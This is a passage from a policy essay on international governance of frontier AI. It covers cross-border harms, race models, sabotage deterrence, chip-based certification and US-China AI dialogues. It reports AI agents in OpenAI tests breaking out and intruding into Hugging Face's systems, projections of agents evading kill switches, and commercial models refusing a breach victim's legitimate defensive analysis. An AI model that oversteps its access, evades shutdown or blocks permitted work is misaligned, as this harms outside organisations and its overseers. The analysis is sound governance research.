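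Larger accidents remain projections. *Sovereign Agents*, from the American think tank CNAS, describes a pathway to irreversible loss of control and, according to Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026), warns that agents able to sustain themselves could threaten national security. A system that nobody could switch off would expose every country to harm, including the one that built it. The July breach makes this easier to imagine but doesn't show how likely it is, since OpenAI stopped its agents and locked away the prototype.

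### Cyberattacks and shared software

Cyberattacks using AI have already crossed borders. Bengio and colleagues, citing AI companies' security analyses, report that criminals and groups associated with states use AI tools in real attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic, an American developer, said that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations around the world and had got into a few. People chose the targets, while Claude did most of the technical work. Companies can report only the misuse they notice on their own systems, so a good deal of misuse probably goes unreported.

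Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) contrasts the July breach, which an agent system carried out from start to finish, with earlier attacks in which AI wrote code, composed fraudulent emails or handled single tasks. The Claude case suggests the change was more gradual. Either way, attackers need fewer skilled people than before, which exposes every country with computers worth attacking. Poorer countries have less to lose than rich ones, but they may also have fewer people to defend their hospitals and banks.

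The developer's state could adopt a standard that requires the kind of monitoring that let Anthropic find the hackers, but how much this would help depends on how good the alternatives are for hackers who lose access.

Flaws in common software expose many countries at once. During the OpenAI tests, agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a JFrog product that software developers use to store and distribute code packages. OpenAI reported the flaw, and JFrog fixed it. Until then, anyone else who found it could have used it against other organisations running Artifactory. Whether the discovery of a flaw harms or helps other countries therefore depends on who learns of it first, and a standard requiring AI developers to report flaws promptly would help protect users in every country.

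Cryptography follows the same pattern, with higher stakes. Banks, governments and phone makers in most countries rely on a few published methods to keep messages secret and to prove who sent them. A practical way to break one of these methods would expose everyone who relies on it, and replacing a method can take years. An attacker can also record encrypted traffic now and read it once the method protecting it is broken. This harm is still a projection. A standard in the developer's state could control who hears about a discovery, but it could not stop someone elsewhere from making the same one.

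### Biological misuse

The evidence on biological weapons concerns what AI might help people do, rather than attacks that have happened. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. This is weaker evidence than a finding that the models would help. A novice with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

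If someone released a contagious disease, it could reach every country, including the attacker's and the developer's. Biological misuse therefore comes closest of the channels to giving states a mutual stake. In the two-state model, the expected harm at home (*ph*) may be enough to make a developer's government act without any promise from abroad. But that government could still do too little, because it would count only its own country's share of the deaths.

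Safeguards in the developer's state would reduce the risk from models that the company runs itself, because the company can refuse dangerous requests and watch for repeated attempts. They would help much less once anyone could download a comparable model. Governments can also use controls that don't depend on AI companies, such as requiring firms that make DNA to order to check what they are making and for whom.

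### Released and stolen models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. Developers of open-weight models publish their weights. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that in July 2026, people in the field widely thought open models were three to six months behind the best closed ones. By that estimate, models with abilities like those in the July breach would become free to download between October 2026 and January 2027. The gap may be longer for an internal prototype, which was more advanced than the models OpenAI sold, but OpenAI also expected open models to reach comparable abilities soon.

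Once a developer publishes a model for download, it can't easily undo the release, and users can sometimes remove the model's safeguards. A standard in the developer's state must therefore apply before release, for example by requiring tests of what the model can do without its safeguards. But the standard would bind only that state's developers. If American companies stopped publishing models while Chinese companies continued, people everywhere could still download the Chinese ones.

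Many exposed countries would not want such a ban anyway. The UN panel found that most states depend on AI systems that they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt. Open models reduce that dependence, since a government can run one on its own computers and see how it behaves. After the breach, dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, urged the US government not to ban open weights. These companies have commercial reasons to oppose a ban, but a health ministry that cannot afford an American subscription might oppose it too.

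A thief who copies a model's weights can use them freely without the developer's consent. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in 2023, but the weights leaked online within about a week of its release. No disaster followed, but that model was far weaker than current ones. A security standard would directly reduce theft, and the developer's state would have its own reason to impose one, because theft would give its rivals an expensive technology.

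### Harms that stay mostly at home

Many of AI's best-documented harms give foreign governments little reason to intervene. When the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring system that helped it wrongly accuse thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, the victims lived in the Netherlands, and Dutch voters and courts could respond. The system was much simpler than frontier AI, but a ministry could make the same mistake with a more advanced one. The UN panel also lists lost jobs and growing inequality. If a company replaces its clerks with software, its own country loses the wages and has to support the unemployed. Replacing a foreign call centre moves that loss abroad, but so does changing suppliers, and no safety standard would prevent it.

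Chatbots that harm their users are an intermediate case. The panel links systems that flatter users and confirm their beliefs to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. The developer may be abroad, but a government can set conditions for selling the product in its country, as it does for foreign cars. It can't protect people this way from agents or attackers that act without its permission.

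Domestic harms can still lead many countries to write similar rules. But each country can get most of the benefit of its own rule whatever the others do, so agreement on such rules would be weak evidence of mutual dependence.

### An air crash, fallout and an AI accident

An AI accident like the July breach differs from the accidents that earlier regimes dealt with.

| | Air crash | Fallout | AI agents breaking into computers |
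|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | People on board and near the site | Mainly countries downwind | Any connected computer, at any distance |
| Speed | Seconds | Hours or days to reach other countries | Seconds to reach a foreign system, then hours or days to spread |
| Visibility | Usually obvious at once | Foreign radiation monitors can detect it | Victims may not notice for weeks |
| Attribution | Wreckage and registration identify the aircraft | Wind and radioactive traces point to the source | May require the developer's own records |
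| Harm to the home state | Common | Usually heavy | Likely, but not certain |

Distance protects a country from nuclear fallout but not from an AI agent. More governments therefore have a reason to care about AI safety, but each may have less reason to pay for it. Finland had a reason to pay for cleaner industry just across its border, but if AI agents could harm any of 190 countries, each government could wait for another to pay.

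**Speed.** The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents is useful because a radioactive cloud takes time to reach other countries. The intruders at Hugging Face spread through several of its internal systems in a weekend. A warning ten days later could help other companies look for intruders, but it would come too late to keep them out.

A Swedish monitor exposed the Chernobyl accident, but no instrument in another country could have measured what was happening inside OpenAI. Hugging Face detected the intruders in its own systems, but even OpenAI's leaders did not know what was happening inside their company. A duty to notify other states would have achieved nothing until OpenAI understood what its agents had done, so a useful standard would have to require monitoring as well as notification.

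Harm from frontier AI can be harder to trace than an aviation or nuclear accident. Aircraft carry registration marks, and engineers can identify a reactor's design from what it releases. After its breach, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events but could not name the attacker. If the developer had been in a hostile country and had said nothing, the breach might still be unexplained. An engineered disease could be even harder to trace, as the long dispute over the origin of Covid-19 suggests. If other states cannot tell which country is responsible, they cannot shut out its products or claim compensation.

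**Harm to the home state.** An airline's accidents often kill its own country's citizens, and most of the badly contaminated land around Chernobyl was Soviet. The July breach likewise hit OpenAI and other American companies. According to the UN panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. American companies also run much of the world's cloud computing, so an American accident has a good chance of hitting American systems first. That gives Washington a reason to impose a standard without a treaty, so foreign governments have less need to persuade it about accidents than about other dangers.

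Those other governments have little to offer in return. Because two countries have 90% of that computing power, most states are in roughly the position Austria was in on nuclear reactors. They are exposed to harm from abroad and have little to lose from strict rules.

### Why misuse is a different problem

A safety standard that only some developers adopt may reduce accidents much more than misuse, because attackers look for the least protected system. Suppose ten developers offer systems of similar ability, each with the same chance of a serious accident. If nine adopt a standard that prevents accidents, the total risk of an accident falls by 90%. The same standard may hardly reduce misuse, because attackers can switch to the tenth system.

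Protection from misuse is therefore close to a weakest-link good, unlike protection from accidents. A government can reasonably say that strict rules against misuse will achieve little while another country's developers sell or publish similar systems. But it also has a reason to adopt the standard once the others have, because the last developer to adopt it closes the last gap. Nearly every government wants to stop private criminals and terrorists, so preventing misuse by them resembles the coordination game in airline baggage more than the prisoner's dilemma.

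AI-enabled cyberattacks differ from plane crashes and reactor accidents when the attacker is a state. No government wants its airliners to crash or its reactors to melt down, but many want to break into foreign computers. A model that finds software flaws can help an intelligence agency spy, and a standard that required every flaw to be reported or limited the model's skill would remove that advantage. In the adoption condition, losing the advantage is part of the cost. The state can also aim its attacks abroad, which lowers the expected harm at home. The same ability can therefore lead other states to want a standard and the state that has it to refuse one, even without a race between developers.

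The US National Security Agency once accepted some danger to its own country in return for access to other countries' computers. It found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and reportedly used it for years without telling Microsoft, although American computers had the same flaw. Hackers then obtained the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it. In May 2017 other attackers built the tool into the WannaCry malware, which spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. The American and British governments formally blamed North Korea that December.

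Defenders want these abilities too. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a victim's investigation from an attack. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. Foreign Policy In Focus covered the incident in *The AI Attack Was American But the Defense Was Chinese* (2026). OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security users. A foreign hospital or ministry could not count on the same access, so it might reasonably oppose a standard that made commercial models refuse more requests, unless the standard also guaranteed access for people defending their own systems.

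## Models of AI competition and proposals to change its incentives

A government that makes its AI developers more careful may also slow them down, and a rival could then overtake them. Let *a* be the advantage a state loses to a rival by being careful. The state will voluntarily adopt a safety standard when *c* + *a* is less than *ph* + *m*.

Suppose the standard costs a state 10 and removes a 0.1 probability of an accident that would do harm of 120 at home, and market access doesn't depend on adopting it. The expected saving is 12, so the state adopts the standard if it loses no advantage by doing so. If it would also lose an advantage worth 8, the total cost is 18 and it refuses. If the harm at home is 200 instead, the expected saving rises to 20 and the state adopts the standard even though it loses the advantage.

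Nobody has measured these quantities for frontier AI, and small differences in estimates can reverse a government's decision. When the harm is 120 and the lost advantage is 8, a government that puts the probability of an accident at 14% should refuse the standard, while one that puts it at 16% should adopt it. No existing test could show which estimate is right. Two governments may also agree about the danger but disagree about whether a few months' lead is worth 1 or 8.

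The value of *a* depends on why a state wants to be ahead. If it only fears falling behind, it loses 8 by being careful when its rival is careless, and nothing when its rival is careful too. It should then do whatever its rival does, which makes adoption a coordination game. A state that wants to dominate loses 8 even when its rival is careful, because it passes up a chance to pull ahead. Two such states both refuse the standard, although each would gain if both adopted it, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the debate over an AI race is about which of these games the United States and China are playing.

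Fear of a very large catastrophe gives a state less reason to be careful if its rival can cause the catastrophe too. When the harm was 200, being careful saved the state 20. If the catastrophe can happen only once and the rival also has a 10% chance of causing it, being careful saves only 18, which is no more than it costs. Airlines that screened bags faced the same problem when other airlines didn't.

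### How a race can make developers careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that many later papers build on. In the model, *n* teams compete to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others, so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

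When no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, a team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* times *e*. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the one case in *n* in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete safety.

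The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ = 2. At this value, the greatest possible capability is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity, extra competitors and information all increase the danger in this model. Information does so because teams that know they are close cut their precautions to win. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity. With an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.3 has a 70% chance of causing a disaster, while one that leads by 1 or more takes every precaution. This result supports the case for one country building a long lead, since a developer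 far ahead of its rivals can be careful and still win.

In the model, the risk of disaster also depends heavily on whether governments fear it more than losing to a rival. Suppose a state values winning at 1, losing to its rival at 0 and a disaster at −9. Its enmity on the model's scale is then only 0.1, and two such states that know each other's capabilities have about a 5% chance of disaster instead of 42%. The risk falls because they are more afraid of the technology, even if they dislike each other as much as before.

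In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also matters. The race's decisiveness is how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance when decisiveness is set to 1 and a 99% chance when it is set to 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners then does more to help a state win.

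Luck also changes the effect of information. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge. They also find that a race becomes more dangerous when the eventual loser has a larger effect on safety, because each state's own care then does less to prevent a disaster. One of their examples of the effect of a mistaken belief about a rival is the atomic bomb. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. In the adoption condition, the American government had overestimated *a*.

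A long lead may be less safe than the 2013 model implies if the rival is desperate. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study published by the research centre GovAI, finds that when competitors are only moderately hostile, or the trailing competitor is not very capable, the trailing competitor does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

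### When rivals can see each other stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. If both men meant what they said, their companies are in a coordination game.

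In the model, two firms advance their technology, and a firm that stops cannot restart. The more advanced firm's progress determines the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When that risk is high compared with the profit from advancing, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, rational firms always end the race by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may keep advancing until a disaster occurs.

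Firms in the model may also be unsure whether their rival is a reckless type that never stops. When they are nearly sure that it is, every outcome ends in disaster. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can do harm, because a firm may wait to see its rival stop before stopping itself.

In September 2026, Amodei called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and other industry leaders voiced support. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms from competition. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked whether firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government. In their model, firms can change speed at any time, and the risk of catastrophe depends on how far the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research. Firms always race when the risk is low. When it is high,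 racing is no longer stable but keeping pace with safety research is. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen.

Suppose that profits rise by 20% a year for both firms when both race, and that safety research moves at half the speed of a race. The firms would then earn more by keeping pace with safety research than by racing if racing brought a yearly disaster risk above about 10%. They might still race, because each also wants to pull ahead. Hidden progress makes this worse, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China. Governments would probably consider a disaster worse than lost profits, which favours restraint, but they would also consider military advantages that the model leaves out.

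Armstrong and colleagues found in their 2013 model that information was dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh generally found it helpful in their 2026 models. Teams in the earlier model choose once, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is. In the later models, a firm can see its rival stop and then respond. An agreement should therefore help each state check whether the others are complying, but it need not reveal exactly how far ahead anyone is.

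### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

The strongest claims for racing concern superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that countries with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it. On this view, *a* is national survival, and democracies should build superintelligence before China does.

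In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this premise but argue that it leads to the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence would let the United States overcome China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack the American project before it succeeded. If China could steal the results, the United States would lose its lead. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it. It would probably give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very fast, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if its makers kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

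Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States would still race. It believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. Racing therefore looks less risky. But an agreement that brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would make holding back the better choice, even for a government that cared only about its own survival.

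They call this a trust dilemma, a coordination game in which both sides prefer mutual restraint. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back. If racing alone were worth 12, the state would race whatever its rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

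People who favour racing would dispute the figure of 2. Someone who expects engineers to solve the control problem, and doubts that China would risk a war, would put it much higher. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) criticises Aschenbrenner on the risk of war. Aschenbrenner's plan seems to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then either intimidate Beijing into accepting American safety rules or overthrow its government with acceptable losses. Those are large assumptions, but Katzke and Futerman also assume a great deal when they treat governments as well-informed and rational.

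Their argument also covers only a race to superintelligence. They accept that a state can seek a general lead in technology without joining such a race. Most governments want better AI for ordinary reasons, such as exports, productivity and intelligence work. A safety standard that slowed those gains would have a downside even if nobody expected to dominate the world.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a pause would serve a state's own interests. It assumes that pausing is completely safe and that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A simplified version of the model shows how much depends on that figure. Suppose that two states are equally capable and that a state racing alone is sure to finish first. A safe win is worth 1 and losing is worth nothing. If both pause, each has an even chance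 of a safe win, for an expected value of 0.5. A state that races alone has an 85% chance of a safe win. A state whose rival has paused should therefore pause too only if a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. At a 5% risk, it would have to be more than nine times as bad.

The full model has four possible situations: both states pause, both race, they could do either depending on trust, or the leader pauses while the state behind sees a chance to overtake and races. The last situation fits the result in the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

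Roussel and colleagues concede that conditions for a pause now appear limited, but think they are improving because fear of losing control of AI is growing. Much of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, which are a weak guide to what the American and Chinese governments believe. Two of the seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes the ban, said that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", but this objection to a unilateral pause does not show that a joint one would fail.

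### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to discourage racing without an agreement, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. Each would therefore threaten to sabotage such a project, perhaps by corrupting a training run or attacking a data centre, and with the right precautions these threats would deter both sides from attempting one. Such deterrence lowers *a* in the adoption condition, because a careful state loses little if its careless rival can't finish.

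MAIM can work only if each side notices in time that the other has crossed a line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show what the computers inside are learning. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt frontier development, identifies a further assumption, that at some level of progress rivals can both detect a project and still stop it.

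*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that projects must be secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but open enough for a rival government to see their progress and sabotage them. The paper also doubts that leaders would order such attacks, because destroying a data centre would be a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China. That doubt makes the threat weak, but as long as leaders might order an attack, a false alarm could start a war. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

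MAIM is meant to deter a bid for dominance, so it would do little for ordinary safety even if it worked. No state would bomb a data centre because a company had isolated a test badly, so MAIM would not have prevented the breach at Hugging Face in July.

### Certificates, imports and chips

A market penalty would be less dangerous than sabotage. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an ICAO-style organisation to certify jurisdictions. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also deny those jurisdictions specialised chips. In the example above, a state faced a total cost of 18 and saved 12 at home, so losing this access would have to cost it more than 6 to change its decision.

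The plan also gives states a reason to withhold the access, because they could lose their own certificates if their laws did not enforce the ban. Trager and colleagues point out that this reverses the usual problem, because states would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules. National regulators would deal with the companies, so a country with leading developers would not have to show those developers' secrets to foreign inspectors. Poorer countries could have the organisation monitor firms for them, which would lower *c*.

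But AI is much harder to stop at a border than an aircraft.

| What crosses the border | How a government can refuse it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Deny permission to enter or land | Almost nothing |
| Online AI service | Order the provider to leave, or block its website | Users who disguise their location |
| Goods made with AI | Require proof of which systems the makers used | AI work that leaves no trace in the product |
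| Downloadable model | Ban its use | Copies that people already have |
| Specialised chips | Deny an export licence | Smuggled chips and computing rented abroad |

An imperfect ban can still hurt a developer, because the customers who pay the most, large companies and public bodies, would mostly obey it. A government could therefore take away much of a foreign developer's revenue even if students kept using its chatbot. The rule on goods made with AI looks much less practical, because when engineers in many countries write software with AI, a customs officer can't tell which system they used for a particular program.

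Refusing an AI service also doesn't keep out an agent that escapes from a foreign laboratory, so a ban mostly serves to punish the developer. It hurts the country imposing it too if local firms lose the best available tools. Only a few companies make frontier models, so a banned developer is harder to replace than a banned airline, whose routes other airlines can usually take over. The threat of a ban will therefore be harder for governments to carry out and for developers to believe.

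Chips are more promising because they are physical and few firms can make them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that only states with internationally certified regulation should be allowed to import the most advanced chips. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment. Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms or training spread over many sites reduced the need for huge data centres.

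China would probably see a chip agreement led by the United States as a continuation of the export controls it already faces. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which had one Chinese co-lead and one based in Britain, says no nation can remain unaffected by AI's risks. It also says technological blockades and zero-sum thinking are making countries less willing to cooperate. A government can therefore accept that it shares a stake in AI safety and still reject a chip agreement as the way to enforce it.

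### When the largest market is also a leading developer

Mexico changed its aviation law after the United States stopped Mexican airlines from adding routes. Certification for AI would need a market that could put similar pressure on the United States, and it is hard to think of one. The European Union could close its market to American models, but their developers would still have their customers at home. The United States could respond by restricting chips or cloud services, which European companies depend on. China also has a large home market, so the threat of losing foreign customers gives it less reason to adopt a standard than it gives a small exporter.

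A country without frontier developers has no lead to lose, so its *a* is close to zero. It would probably join to keep its access to chips and services. Nearly every state could then be a member of the organisation while the United States and China, the two that matter most, stayed out or accepted only weak rules. If the United States adopted a strict standard first, the position would be reversed, since it could offer both a large market and the chips. But it would need its own reason, either fear of accidents at home or confidence that China would follow.

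A leading developer that enforces the standard also has the same conflict of interest that the United States had over Mexico's airlines, but with far more money at stake. The standard might even describe what American companies already do. Independent audits would reduce the suspicion of self-interest, but only if the United States let the auditors refuse it a certificate.

### Research, shared access and a treaty

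Other proposals address different parts of the adoption condition. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions. An expert commission would help governments agree on *p* and *h*, and a joint research project could lower *c* by finding cheaper ways to make systems safe. A partnership that shared advanced AI with countries that lack it could raise *m*. The fourth institution would set standards and perhaps check compliance.

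Ho and colleagues say that a key challenge for that last body is giving countries an incentive to participate, and note that opponents of AI regulation already argue that regulation harms national competitiveness. Sharing advanced systems might persuade poorer countries to join, but it would spread abilities that people could misuse. It would also offer little to a country that already builds such systems.

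Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty with stricter duties. Any developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing would need audits of the model, its security and the company's management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

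Setting the threshold would be difficult. Proposals for international agreements range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference. By Belfield's figures, the lowest threshold would have covered GPT-2, a weak model that OpenAI released in 2019, and even the highest would have covered GPT-4. Thresholds also go out of date. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. A model that needs 10²⁵ calculations today might need only 10²³ in four years and no longer be covered.

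The auditors would also lack good tests. Scholefield and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has said evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe. Some researchers want a test that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether novices could make a biological weapon with its help. Others think developers should bear the burden of proving that their models are safe, a requirement that would probably stop many more projects.

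A power to pause could reduce *a* to almost nothing if it applied to every leading developer at once. If it applied only to one country's companies, it would increase the advantage that country lost. In either case, governments would let an international network stop what they may consider their most important technology. The United States and China have both refused compulsory foreign reviews of their nuclear reactors, which would have been a much smaller concession.

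### What the nuclear analogy can support

Many of these plans borrow from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from that history, covering the early years of nuclear technology, international security, institutions and treaties, and domestic safety rules. Critics of the analogy point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect, and that private companies lead AI development. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas Hiroshima had left little doubt about the danger of the bomb. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" also face the objection that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

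Hatz replies that even when the technologies differ, a comparison can give researchers a vocabulary for deterrence and arms control, help them learn from plans that failed, and make ambitious ideas easier to discuss. This is a reasonable defence, but it sets a low bar. Learning that a nuclear institution would not work for AI is helpful, but it does not show what would. Hatz also left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough depth, so the 43 works included probably overrepresent researchers who find the analogy useful.

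The failed attempts at cooperation may be the most relevant part of this history. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They expect rivals to distrust any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead. China could make the same objection to a certificate backed by American chips.

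Boudreaux and colleagues contrast this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean. The treaty also let the superpowers keep their own weapons, so they gave up much less than the United States and China would under a limit on frontier AI.

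## How governments have acted on frontier AI

The United States and China have accepted no international limit on frontier AI. Nobody can measure how much either thinks it would lose by being careful (*a* in the adoption condition), but their conduct gives some idea. A government that spends money on safety, or gives up an advantage for it, probably takes the danger seriously. Signing a declaration about shared risks requires almost no sacrifice, so a government could sign one whatever it believed.

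### Declarations, 2023 to 2025

In November 2023, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. It states that many of AI's risks are "inherently international in nature" and that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident. Both leading AI powers endorsed the claim that the dangers cross borders, although the declaration did not require them to act on it.

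At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government had almost the opposite complaint, saying that the statement was too vague about global governance and did not do enough to address national security.

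The American position hardened that September, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

### The United Nations in 2026

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. All member states can take part, but the Dialogue covers only non-military AI and can't set binding standards or carry out inspections. A state without AI companies gives up nothing by attending, and it gets a hearing from the states that have them. Attendance, like IAEA membership, is therefore weak evidence that a state would accept technical safety standards.

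The panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach on 21 September 2026, during the weeks when leaders address the General Assembly. Trump used his speech to promote "super intelligence" as a new name for AI (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. Kratsios wrote that his country was committed to dialogue, but that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Despite the panel's warning about collective security, the American position at the UN had hardly changed in a year.

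But the United States was willing to deal with China directly. One likely reason is that a bilateral arrangement covers the rival whose AI most worries US officials and gives no vote to the many countries that would lose little from strict rules.

### One agreement in two texts

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Biden and Xi had agreed the previous November. The American side called the discussion candid and constructive (Watson, 2024, *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson*), and Zhang (2024) quotes a similarly polite Chinese statement. The talks then stalled.

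Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese spokesperson said they had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue now existed and the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) notes that Bessent didn't explain how the system would work.

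Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. The White House published its account late that night, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. The table compares the two texts as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
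| Status of the talks | Established | Agreed to establish |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | Agreed to establish a bilateral channel for SI incidents | Agreed to establish a bilateral channel for AI incidents |

The White House also said that both sides had agreed to use the name "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference probably has no practical effect yet. An American executive order of 29 September told agencies to use the new name without changing the legal definition of AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). But most researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far beyond human ability. If the two governments agreed to require reports of "SI incidents", they could disagree about whether the requirement covered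 a breach by ordinary agents like those in July.

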